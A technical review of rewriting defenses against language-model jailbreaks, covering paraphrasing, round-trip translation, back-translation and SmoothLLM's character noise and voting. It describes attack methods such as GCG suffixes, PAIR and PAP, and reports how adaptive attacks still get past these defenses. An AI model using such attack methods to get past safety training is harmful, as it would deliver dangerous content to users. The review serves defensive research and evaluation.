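# Rewriting and back-translation as defenses against language-model jailbreaks

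## Jailbreaks, refusals and how defenses are scored

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some defenses retrain the model. Rewriting defenses leave the model unchanged and instead paraphrase the user's prompt, translate it into another language and back, or summarize it. Some use several rewrites and decide by vote. Back-translation starts from the model's answer, which is used to infer a plainly worded request that would have produced it. If the model would refuse that request, the original prompt is refused too. A cruder defense scrambles random characters in the prompt. This works well against jailbreaks made of gibberish but less well against those written in ordinary prose, and much of the interest in rewriting comes from the hope that it will handle the second kind better.

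### Why a reworded request can get through

A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text from a very large collection that includes harmful material. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and answering others usefully. After this training, the model refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions, but it usually retains the underlying knowledge, which a jailbreak can draw out.

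*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the explanation of why jailbreaks work that later papers mostly repeat. The first cause is competing objectives. Training pushes the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harm, and a prompt can favor following instructions, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an educational question. The second is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form unlike any of its refusal examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as safety training that overfits to the patterns it contained. The explanation is popular but remains a hypothesis, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for these failures as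 poorly understood.

Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta, at an ordinary randomness setting. With one answer per request, their strictest judge found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request and no change in wording, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Safety training seems to make a harmful answer unlikely but not impossible, and a jailbreak makes one more likely.

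### Token-level and semantic jailbreaks

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token-level jailbreak depends on an exact and usually nonsensical string of them. A semantic jailbreak is in readable language and works through what it means: a fictional frame, say, or a persuasive reason. Five automated attacks recur in the experiments on rewriting defenses:

- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a nonsense suffix to the request and uses the model's gradients, which show how a change of input would shift the output, to improve the suffix token by token.
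- AutoDAN takes jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and refines them with a genetic algorithm, recombining and mutating the versions that work best.
- PromptRS refines a jailbreak by random search, trying random changes and keeping the ones that help.
- PAIR has an attacker model write a readable prompt, look at the target model's answer and revise the prompt, over several rounds.
- PAP uses a model to paraphrase the request into a persuasive appeal.

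GCG is the standard token-level attack, and PAIR and PAP are semantic attacks. AutoDAN also produces readable prompts, but its search requires the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. PAIR requires only sending prompts and reading answers, which any user can do.

Rewriting should affect the two types differently. Almost any change to the wording should break a jailbreak that depends on an exact string, but a faithful paraphrase of a fictional frame preserves the frame, so the jailbreak may still work.

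Some of the gibberish in GCG prompts apparently carries meaning for the model. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had the open chat model Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 of these prompts. The nonsense suffix disappeared in 17 cases and became something recognizable in the other 83, such as a role to play or an odd output format. Human raters who saw an answer and two paraphrases picked the right paraphrase 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a paraphraser that has to turn noise into sentences will also invent some meaning, and the 74% figure is low enough that this may have happened in many cases.

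### Success rates, and what the attacker knows

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak obtains a harmful answer. Papers on defenses often report the defense success rate, which is 100% minus the ASR. An attack that gets many tries at a request succeeds if any one of them works, so the ASR depends heavily on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if each try has an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 90 tries will work about 60% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

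An ASR against a defended model also depends on what the attacker was searching against. Write M for the target model, D(M) for the same model with a defense around it, and A(r, M) for the prompt that an attack finds for request r when it searches against M. A transfer attack sends A(r, M) to D(M): the attacker built the jailbreak on the bare model and then tried it on the defended one. An adaptive attack sends A(r, D(M)) to D(M), so the defense was in place during the whole search. (Many papers also say "transfer" when a prompt made on one model goes to a different model.)

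In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested the PAIR attack on Vicuna-13B with 50 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 92% of them against the undefended model. As a transfer attack, it succeeded on 24% against SmoothLLM, the random-character defense, 20% against paraphrasing of the prompt, and 6% against back-translation. When PAIR could see the defended model's replies, its success rates rose to 98%, 96% and 44%, so SmoothLLM and paraphrasing stopped essentially none of the attacks.

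When PAIR is used as a transfer attack, its search ends once it finds a prompt that works on the undefended model. Nothing in that search favors prompts that would survive a rewrite, so the defense only has to disrupt one particular wording. An adaptive attacker gets a refusal whenever the rewrite spoils the prompt, and keeps trying until a prompt works. Real attackers can do this with any chatbot they can query, whether or not they know how its defense works. A low attack success rate against transfer attacks is therefore a minimum requirement for a defense, but only weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

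Adaptive tests also have gaps. Wang and colleagues ran GCG and AutoDAN only as transfer attacks, because both need a likelihood from the target and a defense with several stages does not readily supply one. This makes the defense harder to test but does not show how robust it is. Other groups have managed to run adaptive versions of these attacks. Robey and colleagues (2025) report in *SmoothLLM* that their defense resists adaptive GCG attacks, and Ji and colleagues include adaptive AutoDAN results in a 2024 preprint of their paper.

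The strength of the search also varies. Wang and colleagues gave PAIR 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, or up to 60 tries per request, while Nguyen and colleagues allowed nine. For adaptive PAIR against SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B, Wang and colleagues measured 98%, while Ji and colleagues report 48.7%. The two groups used different numbers of scrambled copies (three and ten) and different judges, and it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

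### The judge changes the score

A judge, which is nearly always automatic, decides whether each answer counts as a success. Three types of judge are common in work on rewriting defenses.

Phrase matching looks for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a jailbreak. It takes little compute but makes mistakes in both directions. It counts nonsense and unusually worded refusals as jailbreaks, and it can also count compliance as refusal. For example, the list of phrases that Wang and colleagues use to detect refusals inside their defense contains "illegal" and "unethical", so an answer that complies in full but warns that the request is illegal would count as a refusal.

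Alternatively, a second model classifies the answer as a refusal or not. This catches refusals in any wording, but it still counts a useless reply as a jailbreak if the reply doesn't refuse.

In the third type, a model rates the harm from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4 for this and count only a 10 as a jailbreak, so a 9 counts as a success for the defense. Ji and colleagues mix the last two types. They define their judge as a test of refusal, but in the prompt they print, they ask GPT-3.5-turbo for a rating from 1 to 10.

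Suppose a model answers ten harmful requests, and all three judges read the same ten answers. The table shows which answers each judge would count as jailbreaks.

| Answers | Phrase matching | "Does it refuse?" | Rating, only 10 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in stock wording | no | no | no (rated 1) |
| 2 refusals in unusual wording | yes | no | no (rated 1) |
| 2 replies that merely restate the request | yes | yes | no (rated 2) |
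| 2 vague answers with some harmful content | yes | yes | no (rated 6) |
| 1 complete harmful answer | yes | yes | yes (rated 10) |
| 1 complete harmful answer with a note that the act is illegal | no | yes | yes (rated 10) |
| **Attack success rate** | **70%** | **60%** | **20%** |

Moving the cutoff on the rating from 10 down to 5 would double the last figure to 40%.

Measured gaps can be wider still. One of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Over three small models it scored 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% under a stricter judge, a model that gives refusals zero and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the answer is. When they read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna-7B, 31 turned out to be the request itself, translated back into English. The choice of judge also decides which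 attack looks strongest. These are their rates for four of the attacks above on Vicuna-7B:

| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| PAIR | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| PAP | 92% | 18% | 100% |
| Plain request | 30% | 4% | 24% |

A different attack scores highest in each column. We can't conclude from the table which attack is best, because the models are small, there are only 50 requests, some attacks had several answers to choose from, and nobody has checked the strict judge against human labels in this setting. The table does show that a success rate means little unless the judge is specified.

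In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. Three small general-purpose models, asked to judge compliance, caught between 6% and 65%. For every 100 answers that people considered harmful, the classifier would flag about 117 in total and the weakest of the three models about 7. Larger judges or better instructions might well do better, since Gao did not tune the prompts.

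The scoring rule can change even within one paper. For PAP, Wang and colleagues switched from counting only a 10 out of 10 as a jailbreak to counting anything above 1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The second rule is far harsher on the defense, so their PAP and PAIR figures are not directly comparable.

The choice of judge can make a rewriting defense look worse or better than it is. A rewrite can garble a prompt enough that the model gives a vague or irrelevant answer, and phrase matching counts that answer as a jailbreak, which makes the defense look worse. A rule that counts only a score of 10 as a jailbreak makes the defense look better, because a harmful answer that has only become less detailed counts as a complete success for the defense.

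### Where a defense acts, and what it does with a rewrite

A defense can work on the prompt before the model answers, or on the answer before the user sees it. Paraphrasing, summarizing and adding random noise all work on the prompt, which the attacker writes and can tune. Wang and colleagues argue that the answer is safer to work on, because the attacker influences it only through the model. Their argument is reasonable but limited, since 44% of adaptive attacks still got past back-translation.

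Defenses also differ in how they use a rewrite. Some replace the original prompt with it, so the user receives the model's answer to the rewritten prompt. A simple paraphrase defense works this way. So do SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth, which return an answer to one of several altered copies of the prompt. SemanticSmooth, the defense of Ji and colleagues, votes over reworded copies. People with harmless requests also get an answer to a slightly different question. For example, one of the rewrites in SemanticSmooth puts all verbs in the past tense, and it turned "Write a detailed review" of a film into "Wrote a detailed review".

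When a rewrite is used as a check, it only determines whether the system releases the original answer. Back-translation works this way. If the check finds no problem, the user gets exactly what the undefended model wrote, so the defense affects harmless users only through false alarms and delays. A paraphrased prompt could also be used as a check. The system would run the paraphrase and release the answer to the original prompt unless the model refused the paraphrase.

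Outside this literature, "back-translation" often means translating a text back into its original language. This report calls that procedure round-trip translation. As a defense, it translates the user's prompt into French, for example, and then back into English, so "How do I bake a lemon cake?" may become "How does one make a lemon cake?" The back-translation defense uses no second language and doesn't look at the prompt. It takes the model's answer, such as a recipe for lemon cake, and infers that someone asked for one. SemanticSmooth's "translate" step differs from both because it translates the prompt into French without translating it back, and asks the model to reply in English.

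## Random character noise and majority voting

Rewriting was meant to improve on SmoothLLM, a defense that Robey and colleagues released in October 2023. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. The idea came from the observation that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could bring its success rate below 1%. Without those changes, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna-13B and 51% of those to Llama 2-7B.

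Robey and colleagues suggested that future work try paraphrasing instead of character noise. Ji, Robey and colleagues took this up in SemanticSmooth because, they said, no existing defense resisted semantic attacks without losing too much ordinary performance.

### Noise, vote and answer

SmoothLLM has three settings: the number of copies N, the percentage q of characters to alter, and a voting threshold γ. It makes no guess about where a suffix might be, or whether there is one, so it adds noise to the whole prompt. New characters come at random from a set of 100. There are three kinds of noise, shown here on "How do I bake a lemon cake?" with two characters affected:

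- Insert noise adds a random character after each of the chosen positions: "How do I ba7ke a lemon% cake?"
- Swap noise replaces characters at scattered positions: "How do I b#ke a lemon cZke?"
- Patch noise replaces an unbroken run of characters: "How do I bake a leQ;n cake?"

The model answers all N copies separately. A judge marks each answer 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't. The vote is "jailbroken" if the share of 1s is above γ, normally one half, and "not jailbroken" otherwise, including in a tie. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer from those that agree with the vote.

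So if most copies jailbreak the model, the user receives a jailbroken answer. In the GCG experiments, the system couldn't withhold every answer marked 1, because the judge used phrase matching and also gave a 1 to harmless answers, such as a recipe for lemon cake. In effect, the vote is between answering and refusing. If a judge could reliably recognize harmful answers, the system could block them, and most of this procedure would be unnecessary.

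Answers to harmless requests get somewhat worse because the model is replying to a damaged prompt. To avoid this, Robey and colleagues tried a variant that can return the model's answer to the undamaged prompt. It raises γ to (N − 1)/N, so that one refusal among the N copies is enough to make the vote "not jailbroken". As printed, the rule releases the original answer when the vote is "not jailbroken", which would give an attacker the answer that the vote was supposed to stop. They presumably meant to release it only if the model complied with every copy, so that the noise serves only to check the prompt.

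### Results against GCG and PAIR

With swap noise and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies at 10% swap noise cut the rate from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. Patch noise in the same test only cut it to 40% and 11%, probably because an unbroken run of changes can miss the suffix.

Stronger noise doesn't always help. With few copies, the measured attack success rate was sometimes higher at 20% noise than at lower levels. The model often replied that the question consisted of unrelated words and symbols, and phrase matching counted that reply as a jailbreak. These replies weren't real jailbreaks, but they show that the model can't read the request when there is too much noise.

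To test SmoothLLM against an adaptive GCG attack, Robey and colleagues had to build a stand-in for the defense, because GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM's random character changes and majority vote don't provide any. The stand-in adds noise to tokens instead of characters. Suffixes that GCG found against it were no more effective against the real SmoothLLM than ordinary suffixes. This is some evidence of robustness, but the attack may have failed because the stand-in was too unlike the defense.

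The effect on PAIR was weaker and varied by model. With ten copies and 5% noise, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also report a 29-fold reduction on GPT-3.5, but that is the best result from 30 combinations of copy count and noise level. A defender has to choose the settings before an attack, so the roughly sixfold reduction at fixed settings is the fairer number. Robey and colleagues described SmoothLLM as setting the state of the art in the abstract of their 2024 revision, but used the more modest phrase "improved robustness" in the 2025 journal version.

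*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested SmoothLLM with ten copies and 10% swap noise, and used a separate model as the judge. All the attacks were transfer attacks. The table gives success rates without and with the defense.

| Jailbreak | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% → 4% | 3% → 0% | 47% → 0% | 4% → 4% |
| PAIR | 69% → 55% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 5% | 34% → 19% |
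| Popular handwritten template | 90% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| PromptRS | 89% → 68% | 90% → 0% | 93% → 4% | 78% → 56% |

On Vicuna, the defense stops nearly all GCG attacks but only about a fifth of the PAIR and handwritten prompts that otherwise succeed. PromptRS, which combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search, remains effective against the defense on two of the four models. Robey and colleagues had reported near-zero success for the same attack, again with the best of their 30 settings.

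The large reduction on GPT-3.5 doesn't appear in every study either. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate on that model only from 56% to 34%. The papers used different requests and noise settings, so it is hard to say which result is typical. For adaptive PAIR on Vicuna-7B, Lin and colleagues measured a 60% success rate, which lies between the two conflicting figures that other groups reported for Vicuna-13B.

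### The k-unstable assumption

Robey and colleagues also derived a formula, which they call a certificate, for the probability that SmoothLLM stops a jailbreak. They treat the prompt as a request G followed by a suffix S and assume that S is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if k or more characters of S change and works if fewer do.

Let α be the probability that a single noisy copy fails to jailbreak the model. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and swap noise hits M = qm positions, rounded down. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n, the probability that exactly i of those positions lie in the suffix is

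C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up for every i from k upward gives α, apart from a small correction because a random replacement is occasionally the same as the original character. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) as the first factor, which is a slip. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, have the correct version.)

The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies fail to jailbreak the model. With independent noise in each copy, this is like getting at least N/2 heads from N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α:

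Defense success probability = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

A typical GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. For such a prompt and ten copies, the corrected formula gives:

| k | α at 5% noise | Defense success | α at 10% noise | Defense success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
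| 8 | 0.01 | under 0.1% | 0.79 | 99% |

At 5% noise, the guaranteed probability of stopping an attack falls from nearly 1 to 0 as k rises from 2 to 8, and a defender facing a new attack doesn't know k.

### What the vote adds

Majority voting makes whichever outcome is more likely on a single copy even more likely, so it can lower the chance of refusal as well as raise it. Suppose N = 5, so three refusals make a majority, and the model refuses each copy independently with probability 0.7. The vote then results in refusal with probability 0.837. If the model refuses each copy with probability only 0.4, that falls to 0.317, which is worse than using one copy.

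Lin and colleagues show that any defense that votes over N random copies succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε when α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N). With ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires an α of about 0.89. This is quite conservative, although they call the bound tight, because the exact formula gives 95% at α = 0.7.

SmoothLLM draws new noise for each copy, so the independence assumption in these calculations is reasonable for a single prompt. It fails when α is an average over many prompts. Suppose the model refuses every copy of 70% of jailbreak prompts and no copy of the other 30%. A randomly chosen copy is still refused 70% of the time, but all copies of a given prompt get the same result, so voting changes nothing. Protection stays at 70% regardless of the number of copies, whereas assuming independence would give 83.7% with five.

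If the model usually refuses copies of some prompts but not of others, adding copies to the vote can first raise protection and then lower it. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found a similar pattern in majority votes over GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy could rise and then fall as they added calls, because extra votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. For refusals, suppose the model refuses copies of half the prompts with probability 0.7 and copies of the other half with probability 0.4. A single copy then stops 55% of prompts on average. A vote over eleven copies stops about 58%, but with very many copies the share falls toward 50%, because the vote almost always stops the first half and almost never the second.

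Robey and colleagues' results suggest that the damaged copies of a PAIR prompt mostly succeed or fail together. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 47% of the time under the ordinary majority vote and 43% under the stricter variant, where one refusal in ten should be enough to block the attack. If every copy of every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 47% under the majority vote would imply a rate well below 1% under the stricter variant. The gap between that and 43% is far too large to be noise. If the variant worked as they presumably intended, all ten copies of many PAIR prompts apparently still succeeded.

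### Why a semantic jailbreak may not satisfy the assumption

A semantic jailbreak has no separate suffix to break. In a fictional frame, for example, the whole prompt is the attack, and the model can usually still follow the story when a tenth of the letters are wrong. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) treat the entire prompt as the suffix. The number of changes needed to break it, k, then exceeds M, the number of changes the noise makes. The certificate requires k to be at most M, so it offers no guarantee for such a prompt. The defense might still work, but only for reasons the formula doesn't cover.

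The assumption isn't exactly true even for GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra changed more and more characters in jailbreaks for Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B and measured how many still worked. The success rate fell gradually instead of suddenly dropping to zero at some k. For GCG on Llama 2 with swap noise, they fitted the curve 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, where i is the number of changed characters. After six changes, about 4% of the attacks still worked, and the curve levels off at 1.3%. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and leveled off higher.

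They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that a jailbreak still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. This is more realistic, but they estimate ε by averaging over many prompts and use it in the formula for a single prompt. If the same few prompts always survive the changes, voting won't stop them, and the guarantee is too optimistic.

Pratap and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM on more recent models. They collected 100 readable jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 13.33% without a defense and 15.17% with SmoothLLM at ten copies and 10% noise. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts when undefended, so SmoothLLM could not improve their results. On the other two, the success rate fell from 56% to 49% for IBM's Granite 4.1, which could easily be due to chance,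 and rose from 24% to 38% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The increase on Phi-4 is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest of 30 comparisons between models and defenses, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for that. The noise therefore seems to have given no reliable protection against these prompts.

Character noise reduces PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which shows that it can stop some semantic jailbreaks. A defender could add more noise to stop the rest, but noise heavy enough to make a fictional frame unreadable would also make harmless requests unreadable.

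## Rewriting the prompt once by paraphrase or round-trip translation

A rewrite can replace nearly every word of a prompt and still leave it readable, which heavy character noise can't do. In the simplest version, a second language model paraphrases the prompt once, or a translator translates it into another language and back, and the target model answers the rewrite instead of the original. There is no vote and no check on the answer.

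### What has to be true for one rewrite to work

The argument for a single rewrite needs four claims:

1. The jailbreak works only in something close to its exact wording.
2. The rewrite changes that wording.
3. The rewrite keeps the harmful request.
4. The model refuses the request once it is in plain words.

If all four hold, the model reads a plain harmful request and refuses it.

Paraphrasing should usually break a nonsense suffix such as GCG's. Changing a tenth of the suffix's characters is usually enough, and a paraphraser is unlikely to reproduce twenty nonsense tokens by accident. The request comes before the suffix in ordinary English, so it should survive. Some of the suffix's effect could survive too if the paraphraser turns the nonsense into words, as Ji and colleagues found that Vicuna often did. Whether the model refuses the plain request depends on its safety training, which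 varies a lot between models.

A fictional frame is harder to remove by paraphrasing. A harmless example is "An old baker in a stage play teaches an apprentice to make a lemon cake. Write the baker's speech." A good paraphrase might be "Compose the monologue of an elderly pastry cook who shows a trainee how to prepare a lemon cake in a piece of theater." This changes most of the words but keeps the play, the baker and the lesson. If the play is what gets the model to answer, the paraphrase should work equally well. Pratap and colleagues make the same point about semantic attacks in general.

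The wording of a frame can still matter, since a prompt that PAIR found may work partly because of lucky phrasing. Frames also tend to mention the harmful act only indirectly, with a vague synonym or in pieces spread over several sentences. A paraphraser might state the act more bluntly, which would help the defense, or make it even vaguer. Either way, the prompt is still a story rather than a plain request, so we can't assume that the model will refuse.

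A rewrite that preserves the prompt's meaning should therefore do little against a jailbreak that relies on framing. If a rewrite does stop one, either the exact wording mattered more than it seemed to or the rewrite changed the meaning.

### Paraphrasing against nonsense suffixes

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) introduced the paraphrase defense in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They borrowed the idea from computer vision, where a generative model encodes an image and redraws it to try to remove an attacker's small changes. They had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase the prompt, with a one-line instruction and a limit of 100 tokens. They expected the model to restate ordinary instructions well but fail to copy an odd string exactly.

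Their jailbreaks were GCG suffixes of 20 tokens, which they optimized on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They also tried the suffixes on Alpaca-7B, an open model that follows instructions but hardly ever refuses. These are the attack success rates, next to the rate for the same requests without any suffix:

| Model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
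| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Guanaco complies with almost a third of plain requests (last column), so a rate of 33% after paraphrasing doesn't mean that a third of the suffixes still worked.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Let a be the success rate with the suffix, b the rate for plain requests, d the rate with the defense, and s the share of prompts from which the paraphrase removes the jailbreak. If the paraphrase changes nothing else, then

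d = s · b + (1 − s) · a, which gives s = (a − d) / (a − b).

The share s is 1 for Vicuna and 0.97 for Guanaco, so paraphrasing removed nearly every suffix for these two models. For Alpaca the formula gives 8, which is impossible for a share. Removing the suffix could only have lowered Alpaca's rate to about 95%, so something else must have lowered it further, to 88%.

Jain and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 sometimes detecting that the request was harmful and writing a refusal instead of a paraphrase. The jailbreak then has to get past the safety training of two models. This second benefit doesn't depend on whether rewording breaks the jailbreak, but it was small here, about seven points, and a defender could get it more directly by asking the second model whether the prompt is harmful.

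Jain and colleagues also report that paraphrasing reduced successful attacks on Vicuna from 74 to 5. If they used 100 requests, as in their other tests, the rates in the table imply a fall from 79 to 5, and 74 is probably the number of attacks that paraphrasing stopped. No attack that failed with the original prompt succeeded after paraphrasing.

All of these rates come from phrase matching, so some of the remaining successes on Guanaco and Alpaca may be harmless answers. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each plain request, phrase matching found a "jailbreak" for every request. Phrase matching can also make paraphrasing look more effective than it is. In one printed example, GPT-3.5 added the word "illegally" to a request about stealing data, and an answer that complied but repeated this word would have counted as a refusal. However, the answers that Jain and colleagues print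 are real refusals, and such errors seem unlikely to explain much of the fall from 79% to 5%.

Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by 10 to 15% on Vicuna and Guanaco. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing only suspicious prompts. A perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, could pick these out. GCG suffixes are so improbable that the filter caught practically all of them, but it also flagged up to about one harmless prompt in ten. A user whose harmless prompt is flagged would then get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. The combination is sensible against gibberish, but a fictional frame is fluent prose, so the filter would normally miss it and the prompt would not be paraphrased.

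Jain and colleagues didn't test any semantic jailbreaks. In Wang and colleagues' tests with PAIR, paraphrasing helped against transferred prompts but not against the adaptive attack.

### When the model accepts the reworded request

The calculation above assumes that a model refuses a paraphrased request as often as the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* by paraphrasing plainly worded harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. In their version of the defense, the target model itself paraphrases the prompt before answering. They used six small open models, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal.

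Paraphrasing raised the share of harmful requests that the models accepted on five of the six. On Llama-3.1-8B it went from 7.5% to 31.5%, and on Gemma-2-9B from 11% to 21%. The other changes were between a fall of one point and a rise of six, which could easily be chance. (Zhang and colleagues give the number of requests as 250, but their percentages fit about 200.)

They conclude that paraphrasing often preserves harmful intent. That would explain why it doesn't help, but not why it makes matters worse on Llama and Gemma. Perhaps the models paraphrased badly. The same procedure cut Llama's score on an instruction-following test from 75% to 18%, so its paraphrases apparently lost much of what the prompts had asked for. A model might accept a garbled request because nothing harmful is left in it, and the judge could count this as acceptance. Some of the rise may therefore be harmless, and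 Jain and colleagues found no such rise when they used GPT-3.5 as a separate paraphraser. Still, a defender can't assume that a model that refused a request will also refuse a paraphrase of it.

### Round-trip translation

Unlike paraphrasing, round-trip translation was aimed at semantic jailbreaks from the start. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) observed that these prompts often hide the harmful part behind vague or roundabout language. A translator tends to use common, general terms, so a few translations may replace a roundabout phrase with the ordinary one. In their example, "driving while under the influence" came back as "drunk driving", and GPT-4 no longer gave its earlier harmful answer.

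Unlike paraphrasing, round-trip translation is meant to work by losing the disguise while keeping the request. There is little reason to expect it to remove a fictional frame, since a translated story is still a story. At best, the request inside the story becomes easier to recognize.

The defense uses Google Translate to take the prompt through three languages in turn and then back into English. None of the three belongs to the Indo-European family, which includes English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi. Yung and colleagues reasoned that translation into an unrelated language relies on more general terms. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns a different problem, also uses languages from several families to change the text more. In one of its examples, a round trip through Chinese turned the company name "tenaska" into "Fish".

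To check that the wording becomes more generic, Yung and colleagues translated 50 PAIR prompts for each of four models (GPT-4, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2) and averaged the results over ten sets of translations. The translated prompts were 6–7% shorter and had almost 20% fewer words from outside the Oxford 3000, a list of common English words for learners. This fits their explanation, but lost information would produce the same pattern, since turning a company name into "Fish" also lowers the count of uncommon words.

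PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell as they added languages:

| Round trip | PAIR success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One random language | 52% |
| Three random languages | 31% |
| Three languages from outside the Indo-European family | 26% |

Translating through five random languages worked about as well as translating through the three unrelated ones. The defense also transferred to the other models. On average, it stopped about 70% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded, and on Llama 2 it brought PAIR's success rate below 5%.

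The evidence for choosing unrelated languages is weak. If the test on Vicuna used the same 50 prompts, the gap between 31% and 26% is only two or three prompts. The error bars include the variation between the ten sets of translations but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 26% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 40%.

### The comparison with SmoothLLM

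Yung and colleagues say that round-trip translation performs almost twice as well as SmoothLLM, which they report cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 92% to about 50%. The undefended rate for the translation result was 98%, so the two results probably come from different prompts or different tests. Adjusting for the different starting rates makes little difference, since about 27% of the successful jailbreaks still worked after translation and 54% still worked against SmoothLLM.

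A bigger problem is that SmoothLLM's score varies so much between studies. Wang and colleagues measured 24% for it against transferred PAIR prompts on Vicuna-13B, about what Yung and colleagues measured for translation. A fair comparison would test both defenses on the same prompts with the same judge, and would include an adaptive attack, which Yung and colleagues didn't try. Paraphrasing failed against adaptive PAIR, and there is no obvious reason translation would do much better.

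Round-trip translation stopped a little over 70% of GCG attacks on Vicuna. That is surprisingly low, given that paraphrasing stopped about 94% of the successful attacks in Jain and colleagues' test and random character changes stopped nearly all of them in Robey and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be because a paraphraser can drop a meaningless string, whereas a translator is meant to render everything and may copy parts of the string unchanged. The scoring may also have lowered the figure. Yung and colleagues used phrase matching, as in the original GCG work, and this would count a confused reply to a half-translated suffix as a jailbreak.

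### Exposed requests or garbled ones

It isn't clear that translation works by exposing the request. Yung and colleagues compared it with four other rewrites by GPT-4: an ordinary paraphrase, one that replaced words with synonyms, one that changed word forms (verbs into nouns, for example) and one in the passive voice. They discarded cases in which GPT-4 returned the original text. Translation beat these methods by 10 to 30%. If those are percentage points, the other rewrites still stopped roughly 40 to 60% of the jailbreaks.

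That is a large effect for such shallow changes. Putting a prompt into the passive voice doesn't reveal a hidden request or remove a frame, so many of these PAIR prompts must have depended on their exact phrasing, which is plausible for transfer attacks. Translation presumably succeeds partly for the same reason.

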